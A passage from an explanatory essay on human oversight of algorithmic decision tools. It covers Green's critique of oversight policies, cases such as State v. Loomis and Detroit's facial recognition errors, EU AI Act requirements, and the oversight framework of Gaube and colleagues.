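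Some of his evidence shows people trusting algorithms too much. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct at three times the actual rate. Other evidence shows people overriding algorithms badly. US judges often detained defendants whom a risk assessment had recommended for release, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score.

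The higher detention rates don't prove that the judges were wrong in individual cases, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The racial gap at the same score is stronger evidence. By contrast, Green also reports that child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of the errors made by a tool that scored families for risk.

Green's best evidence that oversight rules legitimise tools is the 2016 case *State v. Loomis*. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because if the score can't change any sentence, there is no reason to use it, and if it can,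 the court's worries about its accuracy and fairness still apply.

In that case, human discretion was a condition of using the tool. In some of Green's other examples, officials merely cite human review when they defend a tool, as the Home Office does. That doesn't show they would have given up the tool without that review.

Some tools are so inaccurate that human review can't make their results reliable. After a false face match led to a wrongful arrest, Detroit's police chief blamed poor investigative work, though Green reports that he also admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Suppose 960 of 1,000 matches are false, and an investigator catches 80% of those without rejecting any of the 40 true ones. That leaves 192 false matches and 40 true ones, so 83% of the accepted matches are wrong. If two investigators checked each match, as under the EU's two-person rule, and each independently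 caught 80% of the false ones, about 38 false matches and 40 true ones would remain, so nearly half of the accepted matches would still be wrong.

Green argues that judging an algorithm's prediction is harder than making one yourself. This is plausible for predicting whether someone will commit a crime, but it applies less well to extraction, because checking a number against a highlighted table cell is usually easier than finding it in a long report. The argument is more convincing for inferred relationships and summaries, where the evidence may be scattered or missing.

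The AI Act also closes one loophole that Green identified. A law that restricts only "solely" automated decisions encourages organisations to add a token reviewer. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, adding a reviewer doesn't change a system's risk class. But Green also complained that no policy in his survey required agencies, before adopting an algorithm, to test whether people could oversee it. Articles 13, 14 and 26 of the Act don't explicitly require this either.

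### Testing the overseers

Green instead proposes what he calls institutional oversight. Before a government agency adopts an algorithm for important decisions, it would have to publish a report showing that the algorithm is reliable and suits the decision. If staff are meant to oversee the algorithm, the report would also need experimental evidence that they can. The agency would start with quick tests on members of the public, then test the professionals who would use the algorithm. It couldn't adopt the algorithm until the public or a democratically accountable body had approved the report, and it would have to keep monitoring how staff used it.

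The amount of human involvement would depend on the task. Green thinks an algorithm could work mostly alone if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, and that too much human involvement might then make the results worse. Copying publication years from research papers is a task of this kind, whereas asylum decisions require a lot of judgement about individual circumstances.

Reviewers may check less carefully after months of mostly correct output, so a test before adoption can't show that they will keep catching errors. Green cites evidence that judges' use of algorithms changed over time, which is one reason he wants monitoring to continue.

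An inspector checking compliance with Article 14 could quickly confirm that the system has an override button, a warning and trained staff, but an office that accepted every output could pass that check. The inspector could instead plant errors and count how many the staff catch. This would be more informative but take longer, and someone would have to choose a pass mark. Missing one error in five might be tolerable when the output is used for rough industry averages, but not when it is used to match people to a list of suspected terrorists.

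If staff did badly, the inspector would also have to work out who was responsible, because the provider designs the screen and the deployer chooses and trains the reviewers. Testing the same system in several offices would help, because if reviewers everywhere missed the same errors, the screen would be the more likely cause.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and 18 colleagues (2026) offer a more detailed way to plan oversight. They define human oversight as a deliberate activity assigned to particular people, and judge its effectiveness by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, an override button that nobody uses when it matters isn't effective oversight. Their five preconditions can be applied to the emissions table whose footnote limits a figure to European plants.

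| Precondition | Question for the emissions figure |
|---|---|
| Information is available | Does the screen include the footnote? |
| The reviewer detects it | Does the reviewer notice the footnote? |
| The reviewer interprets it correctly | Does the reviewer realise that the figure must cover the whole company? |
| The reviewer is able to act | Does the reviewer have the skill and authority to reject the figure? |
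| The intervention is feasible | Can the reviewer reject it without too much extra work? |

The questions help locate a failure. In the emissions experiment, the rules were on every screen, yet participants caught only 31% of the errors that broke a rule. Most of those failures were probably in detection or interpretation, and a new override button wouldn't have fixed them.

Gaube and colleagues also distinguish three layers of oversight. In a hospital, a radiologist might correct one report, developers might notice that the system is getting worse and retrain it, and a compliance officer might enforce the rules. Without the second layer, reviewers could end up correcting the same wrong link every time the software runs.

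The researchers turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that two official overseers might each leave the job to the other, a risk that also applies to the two-person rule for biometric matches. They didn't measure whether the template helped anyone catch more errors, and they acknowledge that compliance with oversight rules is hard to test. They also leave open what should happen when effective oversight isn't possible, while Green says the agency shouldn't use the tool in that case.
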